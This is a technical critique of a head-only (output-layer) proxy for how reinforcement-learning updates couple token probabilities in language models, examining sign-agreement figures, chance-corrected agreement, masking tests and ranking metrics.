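The split into two terms breaks down as well. Write the shared matrix's gradient for token j as a_j + b_j, where a_j comes from its use as the output layer and b_j from its use as the input table. The coupling through this matrix is then

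⟨a_j, a_k⟩ + ⟨b_j, b_k⟩ + ⟨a_j, b_k⟩ + ⟨b_j, a_k⟩

The first product is the usual output-layer term, and the second belongs with the body term. The last two appear only in a tied model. b_j is nonzero only in the rows of tokens that appear in the text before j, so ⟨b_j, a_k⟩ measures how much training on k as an output changes how the model processes that text.

A head-only step matches the theory only if the researcher copies the shared matrix and updates just the copy that produces the scores. Applying only the output part of the gradient to the shared matrix would still change the input table.

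Whether the embeddings are tied matters for the 0.7 figure because Cheng and colleagues' three models differ on this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has untied embeddings, according to a public copy of its configuration file (*Qwen2.5-Math-7B / config.json*). The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists tied embeddings for the 1.7B and 4B sizes, so the other two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, should have them too, assuming base models share the architecture of their size. A listing in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) appears to confirm this for the 4B base model.

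Cheng and colleagues say that they updated only the unembedding matrix, but they do not mention copying it first or name the model that gave 0.7. If that model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the test isolated the output layer. If it was one of the Qwen3 models and they left the matrix shared with the input embedding, the head-only update included some of the effect that the proxy is supposed to omit, which probably raised the agreement.

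### When training leaves the output layer frozen

Many people fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside some of them. These adapters usually go on the attention and feed-forward matrices inside the body. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters this way and put no adapters on any transformer's output layer.

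With such a setup, the true output-layer sum is zero, and every token change comes through the body. An output-layer proxy would calculate the effect of parameter changes that never happen. Because the same prediction errors drive both parts of the gradient, the proxy can still give the right direction, but only for tokens where the output-layer sum would have had the same sign as the body sum.

If the two signs are unrelated, a proxy with 0.7 accuracy on full updates would be right half the time on a LoRA update, no better than guessing. Agreement measured under full fine-tuning therefore does not carry over to adapter training. Some LoRA configurations include the output layer, so the list of adapted matrices is worth checking first.

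### Where fine-tuning changes a model

Evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes the end of the network could help justify the proxy. Tomihari tracked how far each group of parameters in Pythia-2.8B moved from its starting point during reinforcement learning with Adam, scaling each group's distance to equal 1 at the end of training. The output layer approached its final distance fastest, ahead of the transformer layers and the input embedding. The same was true with RLOO, another reinforcement learning method.

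This measure divides each group's movement by that group's own final distance, so it doesn't show the output layer's share of the effect. A group that moves 0.9 of a total distance of 1 in the first epoch looks faster than a group that moves 5 of a total of 10, although the second has moved more than five times as far. Noisy movement can also produce a fast start without fast learning. A group that moves steadily in one direction covers half of its final distance in half of the steps, while a group that moves at random covers half in about a quarter of the steps.

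Billa measured changes in hidden states instead of weights, across 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models. Billa passed the same 290 inputs through each model before and after training, compared the hidden states at seven depths, and fitted a line to the amount of change. The change grew towards the output in 189 of 190 runs with standard training. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern with more variation between tasks. Training BERT on question answering mainly changed the top layers, while training it to parse sentences changed the model from about the fifth of its twelve layers upwards.

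Later layers might change more only because they receive larger updates. To test this, Billa rescaled every layer's update after each AdamW step to 0.1% of the length of that layer's weights, keeping its direction. When the models were trained on ordinary next-word prediction, rescaling raised the slope of the line from 0.21 to 0.30 in OPT-125m but lowered it from 0.13 to zero in Pythia-160m. Among the larger models, Pythia had the steeper slope after rescaling, with 0.27 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.10 in OPT-1.3B. Larger updates therefore explain the whole pattern in some models but not in others, and a result from a small model may not hold for a larger one in the same family.

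These depth profiles are evidence against an output-layer proxy, because the more fine-tuning changes the final hidden state, the more the proxy omits. Billa's equalised runs group the output layer with the embeddings and the final normalisation, so they can't isolate it. They also include no reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, Mukherjee and colleagues found that neither SGD nor AdamW concentrated its weight changes in particular layers. Billa came closer to testing what a mostly frozen model can do by unfreezing BERT-base from the output end and training it for 2,000 steps on its original task of filling in masked words. The final loss came within 5% of the loss from full fine-tuning only when training included at least the top six of the twelve layers.

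## Comparing the two updates token by token

After choosing an optimizer and deciding which parameters count as the output layer, a researcher can test the proxy directly. Starting from the same model and using the same answers, they take one step that updates all the parameters and another that updates the output layer alone, then check whether each token's probability moved in the same direction under both. Cheng and colleagues found that about 70% of tokens did. Depending on how many tokens each update made more likely, that figure could mean that the output-layer step predicts the full step fairly well or hardly at all.

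### Why direction is worth measuring

Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Magnitude* that the direction in which reinforcement learning moves a model's predictions matters more than the distance, which is all that many studies measure. They track the signed difference between each token's log-probability before and after training. A preprint of the same work, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes an experiment on competition mathematics problems. The original model wrote the answers, but whenever it chose a token that training had made much less likely, the trained model chose the replacement. Replacing about 10% of the tokens this way brought the original model up to the trained model's accuracy. Choosing the positions by the size of the difference between the two models' predictions took clearly more replacements, and choosing them by the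 model's uncertainty took more still.

The preprint also compares text from the two models. Signed differences have a positive tail in the trained model's text and a negative tail in the original model's, while measures of size are almost the same in both. This is weaker evidence because a model, on average, gives the tokens it samples a higher log-probability than another model does, so the contrast partly follows from the definition.

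The replacement experiment used differences that had built up over a whole training run, and it selected tokens with large falls. It is therefore good evidence that the direction of large changes matters, but not that the direction of very small changes does.

### The procedure

A matched comparison has six steps:

1. Save a checkpoint of the model, including the optimizer's running averages.
2. Sample one batch of answers, score them, and store the token IDs and advantages.
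3. Run the training software over the batch without updating anything, and record every token's log-probability.
4. Take the full step, run the training software over the same batch again, and subtract the old log-probabilities from the new ones.
5. Reload the checkpoint, take the head-only step, and measure the changes in the same way.
6. Compare the two changes for each token.

Cheng and colleagues used the same batch for both updates in their sign test. In a related experiment, which compared an update on all the answers with an update on only the correct ones, they describe reloading a saved checkpoint so that both updates started from the same model. After each update, they measured every token in the original batch, including tokens that one of the updates had left out. Measuring only the tokens in the loss would have missed the effect on the rest.

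Step 2 stores token IDs because different token sequences can produce the same text. A model might generate "The" as "T" followed by "he", but if only the text were saved, re-encoding it would give a single token. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, decoded and re-encoded answers from four models. At most 5.2% of answers came back with different tokens, and at most 0.08% of all tokens changed.

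Small edits like these can still change an update substantially. When Dong and Qin trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on three-digit addition and split one random token in each answer into two, the update moved 0.556 times as far as it did when they replaced the whole batch. Their edits were much denser than the changes they found in ordinary re-encoding, so this result doesn't estimate the damage in a real system. Still, storing the token IDs takes little effort and removes the problem.

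As a control, Dong and Qin also repeated the same update from the same checkpoint and got a difference of exactly zero in all 17 runs they checked. This control is worth copying because if a full update differs from its repeat, some of its disagreement with the head-only update comes from the software.

### Why the training software should do the measuring

Reinforcement learning systems usually generate answers with a fast sampling engine such as vLLM and update the model with separate training software. Both can report log-probabilities, but their values differ even when the weights are identical. According to *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026), this is partly because the two programs round at different points. A GPU routine that combines several operations can keep an intermediate result in 32 bits, while separate routines may round it to 16 bits to store it between operations.

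*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that in GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference in log-probability between the sampling engine and the training software was small, but for some tokens it came close to 1.0, a factor of nearly 2.7 in probability. In one sentence from Qwen3-8B, the two programs gave the highest probability to different tokens at one position. Taking the "before" value from the sampling engine and the "after" value from the training software would add this difference to every token change, and it could easily exceed the effect of a single step. Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem by using the training software for both values.

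The same program can also give different values for the same text when the batch size changes. The order in which a GPU adds numbers affects the rounding, and in some software that order depends on the batch size. The passes before and after the update should therefore batch the answers the same way.

### How small a change still has a direction

Cheng and colleagues count a token as stable if its change is at most one millionth, which would take a probability of 0.5 to 0.5000005. For the sign test, they say that they recorded whether each token's two changes had the same sign, but they don't say how they handled stable tokens.

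How we count tokens that barely move can change the measured agreement considerably. Suppose a batch has 1,000 tokens, and 200 of them barely move under either update, with signs that match half of the time by chance. Of the other 800 tokens, 600 match. Comparing signs across all tokens gives an agreement of 0.70, and dropping the 200 stable tokens gives 0.75. Treating "stable" as a third category, so that those 200 count as matches, gives 0.80. Tokens whose log-probability does not change need a rule too, because common numerical libraries give zero a sign of 0. Code that checks whether two signs are equal will therefore count a token as a match if neither update changes it.

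Rounding makes it doubtful that a change of a few millionths has a meaningful direction. In *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of one millionth, the same rate that Cheng and colleagues used. After the first optimizer step, 99.42% of the bfloat16 weights still had their original values. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models at a learning rate of three millionths and found that about 99% of the weights stayed the same at each step, although about 99% of the parameters had nonzero gradients.

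The training software keeps 32-bit copies of the weights, which accumulate updates too small to change the bfloat16 values. But a forward pass in bfloat16 uses only the rounded values, so the measured token changes come from the small, uneven sample of weights that cross a rounding boundary at that step.

The scores may also be stored too coarsely to show small changes. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, so a stored score in that range cannot change by only one millionth.

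Cheng and colleagues do not state the precision of their forward passes. If they used bfloat16, errors from rounding the output layer would be the same in both updates and would raise the agreement between them, while errors from rounding the body would appear only in the full update and would lower it. Repeating the update would not reveal either error, because the same weights would round the same way each time.

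A researcher who cannot measure in 32-bit precision could use stochastic rounding, as Nazemi and colleagues did. This method rounds each weight up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. Repeating the measurement with different random draws would show how large a token's change has to be before its sign stops depending on the rounding. That size would be a better threshold than a fixed value of one millionth.

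### Tokens that move against their own advantage

The simplest predictor of whether a token's probability will rise or fall is the sign of its advantage. *GDEPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, states that this sign alone determines whether an answer's probability rises or falls. That would follow if each answer were trained on separately, but training on the rest of the batch also affects the answer's probability.

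Nearly half of all tokens were exceptions, which Cheng and colleagues call "token flipping". The pattern held in all three models they tested, and the changes were about as large in correct answers as in incorrect ones.

Some flipping is unavoidable when a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt start with the same tokens. Suppose both begin with "To". The model has only one probability for "To" at that position, so an update that raises it moves against the incorrect answer's advantage, and one that lowers it moves against the correct answer's advantage. The same is true of every other token in the shared opening.

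This makes one conflicting result hard to accept as stated. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reports a check on the first ten steps of training Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics problems. In that check, 17.3% of token changes went against the sign of the advantage when vLLM was the sampling engine, and none did when the engine matched the training software exactly. But if a correct and an incorrect answer share an opening and its probability changes, the change must go against the sign of the advantage in one of them, so "none" can't be true of all the tokens in such a batch. The paper gives few details, so the check may have covered only some tokens. A software mismatch in the measurements also can't explain the flipping that Cheng and colleagues saw, because they measured both log-probabilities with the training software.

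Because of flipping, a prediction based on the token's own advantage is right only slightly more than half of the time, so it is a weak baseline for judging the proxy.

### The published agreement

Cheng and colleagues trained their three Qwen models on a public set of mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 problems, and the researchers divided the answers among four updates. In the sign test, the share of tokens with matching signs stayed stable throughout training and levelled off near 0.7.

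They conclude that the proxy "closely tracks" the full update, but an agreement of 0.7 doesn't support so strong a claim. The result is steady, so 0.7 is unlikely to be an accident of one checkpoint, but that doesn't make it high. Agreement would also be steady if both updates tended to raise most tokens at every step.

They use the proxy mainly to support the claim that strong coupling is rare and occurs mostly between two occurrences of the same token that the model predicts with low confidence. Sign agreement is only indirect evidence for this, because it tests the total change for each token rather than which pairs of tokens contribute to that total. Their masking test is more direct evidence.

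### How often unrelated updates would agree

If one update raises a share a of the tokens and the other raises a share b, and the two are otherwise unrelated, they will agree on ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the tokens. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two classifications, corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An observed agreement of 0.7 gives very different kappas depending on how many tokens the updates raise:

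| Share of tokens that each update raises | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

In a batch of 1,000 tokens, the last row would mean that 650 tokens rise under both updates, 50 fall under both, and 300 move in opposite directions. Of the 200 tokens that fall under the full update, the proxy would correctly predict only 50. Guessing the same number of falls at random would catch 40 on average. Predicting that every token rises would be right 80% of the time.

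The rate of token flipping is not enough to tell which row applies. If half of the tokens come from correct answers, and rising tokens are equally common in correct and incorrect answers, then half of all tokens move against their advantage whether 50% or 80% of them rise. Chance agreement depends on the shares of rising and falling tokens under both full and head-only updates. Cheng and colleagues plot these shares for full updates but do not give them for head-only updates.

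Some training steps can be expected to have a net positive or negative advantage. The advantages of all the answers to a prompt add up to zero, but their sum over tokens does not if the incorrect answers are longer. Training software may also split the answers to one prompt across batches, so that an update contains more correct answers than incorrect ones or the reverse. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that under Adam, a net positive or negative advantage moves every rarely sampled token by the same step. Both updates in the sign test could share this drift.

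Researchers should compute chance agreement separately for each step, because averaging over the run can hide changes in the share of tokens that each update raises. Suppose both updates raise 80% of the tokens in half of the steps and 20% in the other half, and they agree on 70% of the tokens in every step. Over the whole run, each update raises 50% of the tokens, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40. Within each step, chance agreement is 0.68 and kappa is only 0.06.

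The proxy can still be useful when kappa is low. If the head-only update correctly shows that most tokens will rise, it helps someone studying the overall effect of a step, but not someone looking for the particular tokens the step harms. Publishing the four counts (up under both updates, down under both, and the two kinds of disagreement) would let readers calculate whichever figure they need.

It also helps to compare the proxy with simple baselines on the same tokens. The proxy scores 0.7, while predicting each token's direction from the sign of its own advantage scores slightly more than 0.5, assuming that both figures treat stable tokens alike. This is the best evidence for the proxy, because it means that the output layer captures some of the coupling that the advantage misses. The other obvious baseline is to predict the more common direction for every token, and the published figure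 doesn't show whether the proxy beats it.

A full update on a different batch would be a more demanding baseline, because updates on different batches can have a good deal in common. In Dong and Qin's addition experiments, updates on two separate batches had an average cosine similarity of 0.308. If such an update agreed with the original one on, say, 65% of the tokens, most of the proxy's apparent success would come from changes that almost any batch would cause.

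### What 0.7 would mean as a correlation

Agreement can also be expressed as a correlation, under some assumptions. If the two sets of token changes have means of zero and are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the expected agreement is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An agreement of 0.7 then corresponds to ρ = sin(0.2π), or about 0.59, so the head-only changes would account for about 35% (ρ²) of the variance in the full changes.

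The same assumptions give a rough estimate of the body's contribution to the token changes, which the proxy omits. If the body's and the output layer's contributions are independent, a correlation of 0.59 means that the body's contribution has about 1.4 times the spread of the output layer's. If the two contributions have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the body's would need about 2.5 times the spread to give the same agreement.

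These numbers are illustrative. Real token changes are unlikely to be normally distributed, since most are tiny and a few are large, and a shared drift would violate the assumption of zero means. A researcher who has run the test has both changes for every token, so they can compute the correlation directly instead of inferring it.

*Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) is a good example of reporting more than the sign. It changed the parameters of one layer of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to raise the scores of chosen tokens in 100 examples, and compared each actual change in score with the change the gradient predicted. For step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.001, a fitted line had a slope between 0.97 and 1.00, and the predictions explained more than 99% of the variance. The approximation broke down at a step size of 0.1. This test checks whether a step is small enough for first-order formulas to apply. It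 does not show that one layer can stand in for the whole model, because the predictions used the gradient of the same parameters that the test changed.

To test the assumption of independence, a researcher could fit a line in the same way to full changes against head-only changes. If the body's contribution is unrelated to the output layer's, the slope should be 1. A slope above 1 would mean that the body tends to reinforce the output layer's effect, and a slope below 1 would mean that the body tends to oppose it. Before interpreting the slope, the researcher should take a third step that changes only the body and check that the body-only and head-only token changes add up to the full changes. If they don't, either the step is too large or rounding or gradient clipping has altered it.

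### Large changes, uncertain tokens and few prompts

Agreement gives every token the same weight, so very different results can produce the same value of 0.7. Suppose that the full update changes 900 tokens by 0.0001 and 100 tokens by 0.01. A proxy that is correct on all 100 large changes and 600 of the small ones has an agreement of 0.70. So does a proxy that is wrong on every large change and correct on 700 of the small ones. Weighting each token by the size of its change under the full update gives 97% for the first proxy and 6% for the second. A report should include both the weighted and unweighted figures.

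Grouping tokens by the size of the full change shows whether the proxy gets the important changes right. But someone who uses the proxy to avoid a full update sees just the head-only change, so a report should also group tokens by the size of that change to show how far a large one can be trusted. If the contributions were normal and independent, and the two changes had the same sign for 70% of tokens overall, a head-only change of half a standard deviation would have the right sign about 64% of the time, and one of two standard deviations about 93% of the time. If real results showed no such rise, large head-only changes would be no more reliable than small ones.

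Results should also be reported separately for confident and uncertain predictions. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* derives that the total push on the scores at a position is proportional to one minus the probability of the sampled token. At equal weight, a token with a probability of 0.99 therefore produces one fiftieth as much push as a token with a probability of 0.5. In a training step that the preprint examined, low-probability tokens were rare but accounted for most of the total gradient. Near-certain tokens can therefore make up most of a plain count while contributing little to the update. Cheng and colleagues' structural claim is about low-confidence tokens, so agreement on those tokens would be better evidence for it than agreement on all tokens.

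Treating tokens as independent makes the measured agreement look more precise than it is. A batch of 256 answers with 500 tokens each has 128,000 tokens, which would give a standard error of about 0.0013 if they were independent. But answers to the same prompt share openings, phrases and mistakes, so agreement is correlated across their tokens. If the batch covers 32 prompts and agreement varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.08, the standard error is about 0.014, or 11 times as large. A researcher can estimate this standard error by repeatedly drawing 32 prompts at random with replacement and recomputing the agreement from all of their tokens, then taking the standard deviation of the results.

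That procedure covers only the variation between prompts, because all the tokens in the batch respond to the same two updates. The comparison also needs several batches, checkpoints and models. Dong and Qin computed their measure separately for each random seed before averaging, and plotted the individual seeds so readers can see whether one unusual run produced the result.

The rule for excluding tokens should be set before anyone sees the agreement. An exclusion rule changed the result of a separate experiment by Dong and Qin, who trained 18 pairs of models, one model in each pair on the original tokens and the other with a tenth of the tokens split. Over all 18 pairs, the models trained on the original tokens were more accurate by an average of 1.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 3.8). The preregistered plan excluded two pairs because the model trained on the original tokens had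 scored below 10%, which raised the average to 2.9 points (1.0 to 4.6). Dong and Qin led with the result for all the pairs because the exclusion depended on part of the outcome and favoured the original tokens. Dropping stable tokens from a sign test carries the same risk, since the measured changes determine which tokens remain, so a report should also give the agreement with every token included.

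## Testing whether effects keep their order

A proxy that gets the direction wrong for three tokens in ten could still show which training tokens have the most influence on a given token. Cheng and colleagues ran a masking test that addresses this question, using both head-only and full updates, and got very similar averages. But those averages cover only four groups of tokens, which the researchers defined partly by using the proxy.

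### The masking test

Masking a token means leaving it out of the loss. The model still receives the token as input, but the update no longer pushes its probability up or down.

The test compares two updates that start from the same model. The normal update uses the whole batch, and the masked update masks a chosen set of tokens. The masking effect on some other token, the candidate, is its log-probability after the normal update minus its log-probability after the masked update. If these are −1.15 and −1.18, the masking effect is +0.03, which means that including the chosen tokens in the update raised the candidate's probability by about 3%.

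For a small plain gradient step, the masking effect on candidate c is the part of the coupling sum that comes from the masked tokens:

masking effect ≈ (η/N) Σ_{k masked} A_k ⟨g_c, g_k⟩

Anyone repeating the test should keep N fixed when masking tokens. If N shrinks, the masked update gives each remaining token slightly more weight, and the measured effect also includes that change.

Cheng and colleagues summarise the effects of masking on many candidates with two statistics. Boost Rate is the share of candidates with a positive effect, and Mean Boost is the average effect. If the effects on four candidates are +0.05, +0.01, −0.02 and +0.04, Boost Rate is 75% and Mean Boost is 0.02.

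Boost Rate depends on how many tokens the test masks. Suppose each masked token has a 60% chance of raising the candidate and otherwise lowers it by the same amount, independently of the other tokens. Masking one token then gives a Boost Rate of 60%, but masking nine gives 73%, because most of the nine raise the candidate more often than any single token does. Boost Rates from tests that mask different numbers of tokens are therefore not comparable.

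### Results for four kinds of masked token

The output-layer formula predicts that coupling is strongest between low-confidence occurrences of the same token. Cheng and colleagues used SGD to test the two conditions, low confidence and a shared token, separately and together.

| Masked tokens | Boost Rate, head-only | Boost Rate, full | Mean Boost, head-only | Mean Boost, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
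| Random | 50.60% | 50.21% | −0.0039 | +0.0048 |
| Same token only | 66.20% | 66.41% | +0.0224 | +0.0241 |
| Low confidence only | 44.20% | 43.04% | −0.0004 | −0.0012 |
| Same token and low confidence | 74.12% | 75.00% | +0.0301 | +0.0306 |

Random tokens raise the candidate about as often as they lower it. Tokens that meet both conditions raise it three times out of four, whether the update changes only the output layer or the whole model. The right-hand figures for each statistic come from full updates rather than a formula, so they show that tokens selected with the proxy's help affect the candidate when every parameter can change.

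The low-confidence row also fits the formula, which predicts weak negative coupling for most pairs of different tokens. Many small falls and fewer, larger rises would produce a Boost Rate of 44% with a Mean Boost near zero.

The formula predicts the sign of the coupling, but the masking effect also depends on the sign of the masked token's advantage. Masking a strongly coupled token from an incorrect answer should have a negative effect. If half of the masked tokens had negative advantages of similar size, Boost Rate would stay near 50% however strong the coupling was. A rate of 75% therefore suggests that the masked tokens mostly had positive advantages, but the test description doesn't include their signs. A replication should report results separately for positive and negative advantages.

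Cheng and colleagues also grouped masked tokens by coupling strength. Boost Rate rose steadily with strength, and the curves for head-only and full updates were close. They measured strength as the cosine similarity of the output-layer gradients, which ignores the gradients' lengths. Two confident predictions of the same token can have almost parallel gradients that are both too short to have much effect, so a ranking by cosine similarity can differ from a ranking by actual effect.

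In a further test, masking more of the top-coupled tokens raised both statistics. This is expected if most of the individual effects were positive, since the effects of masked tokens add up. The result shows that the effect in each set did not come entirely from a single token, but it gives little further information about whether the proxy ranks tokens correctly.

### Why averages can agree when tokens don't

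The close match in the table is compatible with a sign agreement of only about 0.7, because averaging over a group keeps what the two updates have in common across candidates and removes most of what differs from one candidate to the next.

The Boost Rates in the last row are 74.12% and 75.00%. If both updates used the same candidates, they could agree on the sign of the masking effect for as few as 49% of candidates or as many as 99%. They would agree on 62% if they raised candidates independently of each other.

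The same applies to the size of the effects. If the effects under the full update are roughly normal, an average of 0.0306 with 75% of values above zero implies a standard deviation of about 0.045. Suppose the effects under both updates have this average and spread, but a candidate's effect under one gives no information about its effect under the other. With 400 candidates, the two averages would typically differ by only about 0.003. The averages would therefore agree closely, but using the proxy to find the most affected candidates in the group would work no better than chance.

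Cheng and colleagues could settle this without further training. They already have every candidate's masking effect under both kinds of update, so they could plot one against the other within each row and report the correlation. Pooling the rows would be less informative, because differences between row averages would produce some correlation even if there were none within any row.

### How much the matched order proves

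Both updates put the four groups in the same order by Boost Rate: low confidence only, random, same token only, then both conditions together. Four groups have 24 possible orders, so two random orderings would match with probability 1 in 24.

Head-only and full updates give almost the same order by Mean Boost, differing only in the bottom two places. Random tokens have the lowest average under head-only updates, and low-confidence tokens have the lowest under full updates. Two random orders of four items have a one-in-six chance of being identical or differing by only one swap between neighbours.

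The averages for random tokens also give a sense of the noise, since they differ by 0.0087 between the two updates. Adding the low-confidence condition to the same-token condition raises Mean Boost by less than that (0.0077 under head-only updates and 0.0065 under full updates). The evidence that same-token pairs matter is therefore much stronger than the evidence that low confidence makes them matter more, unless the effects of coupled tokens are much less noisy than those of random ones. Standard errors for each row would help settle this.

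Random orders are also the wrong comparison, because in an untied model the full update contains the head-only update. If the output layer produced most of the effect, the two updates would order the effects the same way regardless of how the body changed.

For small steps, subtracting the head-only average from the full average gives the body's average contribution. It is +0.0087 for random tokens, +0.0017 for same-token pairs, −0.0008 for low-confidence tokens and +0.0005 for tokens that meet both conditions. If the body had boosted the same pairs as much as the output layer does, Mean Boost in the last row would have been about 0.06 under full updates instead of 0.0306. These differences may be mostly noise, and a learning rate of 0.1 may be too large for the contributions to add exactly. Still, they give no evidence that the body, like the output layer, boosts uncertain occurrences of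 the same token more than other tokens.

Two explanations fit these numbers. The body may have had little effect on any candidate, in which case the result might hold under SGD but not under Adam. Or the body may have had large effects that raised some candidates and lowered others, in which case the averages would hide errors that matter when studying a particular token. A masking test that updates only the body could distinguish between the two.

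### Tokens that the proxy never selects

The masking test supports only part of Cheng and colleagues' claim that coupling is sparse under full training. It shows that uncertain occurrences of the same token matter, but it doesn't show that only a few other tokens matter.

This is the distinction between precision and recall in a search engine. Precision is the share of retrieved items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that the search retrieves. Suppose 100 tokens in a batch strongly affect a candidate under the full update, and the proxy selects 20 of them and no other tokens. The proxy then has 100% precision but 20% recall. Masking the 20 tokens will produce a clear effect, but the test won't show that the proxy missed the other 80.

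The missed tokens would probably be a biased sample, since many would affect the candidate mainly through the body, as "cat" can affect "kitten". A rule that selects only identical tokens would exclude these. Some would fall into the random and low-confidence groups, but they would hardly change the average among thousands of unrelated tokens.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

With an effect for each token under both updates, a researcher can compare two full rankings and not just four averages. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If no two effects are equal, it is

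1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of tokens and d is the difference between a token's two ranks. It equals 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's tau instead looks at every pair of tokens and subtracts the share of pairs in opposite orders from the share in the same order.

Suppose a batch contains ten tokens that might affect a candidate, and a researcher masks them one at a time:

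| Masked token | Effect, full | Rank, full | Effect, head-only | Rank, head-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.090 | 1 | 0.020 | 3 |
| B | 0.080 | 2 | 0.018 | 4 |
| C | 0.030 | 3 | 0.040 | 1 |
| D | 0.025 | 4 | 0.035 | 2 |
| E to J | 0.012 down to 0.001 | 5 to 10 | 0.010 down to 0.001 | 5 to 10 |

Four tokens have each moved two places, so Σ d² is 16 and Spearman's correlation is 0.90. Only 4 of the 45 pairs are in opposite orders, so Kendall's tau is 0.82. But the proxy's top two tokens are not the two with the largest effects under the full update. Masking the proxy's top two would remove an effect of 0.055, while masking the two with the largest effects would remove 0.170.

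Top-k overlap is the number of tokens that appear in the first k places of both rankings. In this example, it is 0 out of 2 for k = 2 and 4 out of 4 for k = 4, so k should match the number of tokens the researcher intends to use. However, overlap counts near ties as complete misses. If the full effects of A, B, C and D were 0.031, 0.030, 0.029 and 0.028, the overlap for k = 2 would still be 0 out of 2, but the proxy's top two tokens would capture 93% of the largest possible effect. The captured effect is therefore worth reporting too, and in the original example it is 32%.

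Rank-biased overlap is a single number that gives more weight to the top of the list. It averages the overlap at every depth, with weights that shrink by a constant factor p from one depth to the next. In the example, it is 0.78 with p = 0.9 and 0.21 with p = 0.5, if we count everything beyond the tenth place as agreeing. Whether the proxy appears good or bad can depend on p, so researchers should choose p before they see the rankings.

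The choice between Spearman and Kendall usually matters less. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025), which compares several ways of scoring training data, calculated both and found that low values of one went with low values of the other. Neither measure can replace a check of the top items. *Representing Entity Importance in AI Knowledge Systems* (2026) compares two rankings of 482 entities, one by audience ratings and the other by structural authority, and reports a Spearman correlation of 0.23. The correlation was statistically significant (p < 0.000001), but the two top tens shared only one entity.

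The opposite can happen with token coupling, because most pairs of tokens barely affect each other. If two rankings of 10,000 tokens have the same top 20 in the same order, but noise determines the order of the rest, Spearman's correlation will be close to zero even though the proxy is excellent for finding influential tokens.

Overlap should also be compared with chance. Two random selections of 100 tokens from a batch of 128,000 would share 0.08 tokens on average, so an overlap can be far above chance and still too small to be useful. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. It compares two rankings of 100,000 training documents, one by a text-matching score that takes little compute and the other by a compute-intensive estimate of each document's influence on the model's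 answer. For OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared only 11% of their documents, although that is about 110 times the overlap expected by chance.

Anders and colleagues suggest using a low-compute method to retrieve a long list and a high-compute method to reorder it. The same approach could work for token coupling, with the proxy used to produce the long list. How well it works depends on how many of the most influential items are in that list, since reordering can't restore an item the proxy left out. In Anders and colleagues' experiment, the low-compute method's top 1,000 contained only 28% of the high-compute method's top 100.

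### A test that could find missed tokens

A stronger masking test would select tokens in three ways (by full-gradient coupling, by proxy coupling and at random) and then apply full updates in all three cases. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for whole training examples. Its full-gradient and output-layer methods also differed in other ways, such as the checkpoints used, so a test of the proxy itself should keep everything else the same.

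Computing full-gradient coupling takes a lot of compute for all pairs of tokens, but not for a sample of candidates. Moving all the parameters a short distance ε along a candidate's gradient g_c changes the log-probability of every other token k by about ε⟨g_k, g_c⟩. So one backward pass for the candidate and one forward pass over the batch give the candidate's coupling with every token in the batch, and the researcher needs to store only one full gradient at a time. Moving only the output layer or only the body gives the corresponding term of the coupling. As in the sign test, the forward passes should run in 32-bit precision.

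For each candidate, the researcher multiplies every coupling by the token's advantage and selects, say, the 20 tokens with the largest positive products. Tokens with large negative products need a separate test because their effects would cancel those of the positive ones. With small SGD steps, masking the 20 tokens chosen by the full gradient gives the largest effect that any 20 tokens could have, an upper bound that the published test lacks.

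The proxy's score is then the share of the possible improvement over random selection that it achieves. Suppose random masks have an average effect of zero and the proxy's masks have one of 0.0306, as in the last row of the published results. The proxy would score 96% if masks chosen by the full gradient had an effect of 0.032, but about 25% if they had an effect of 0.12, and the published figures are compatible with both.

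The random masks should also remove about as much gradient as the selected ones. Low-confidence tokens have larger gradients than most, so masking 20 of them changes the update more than masking 20 typical tokens, even if none is specially connected to the candidate. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) took this precaution in an experiment that inserted three different passages into a model's pretraining data, each of which changed the length of the batch gradient by about 0.1%. The low-confidence row of the published masking test is a partial control of this kind, and it rules out gradient size alone as the explanation for the high Boost Rate.

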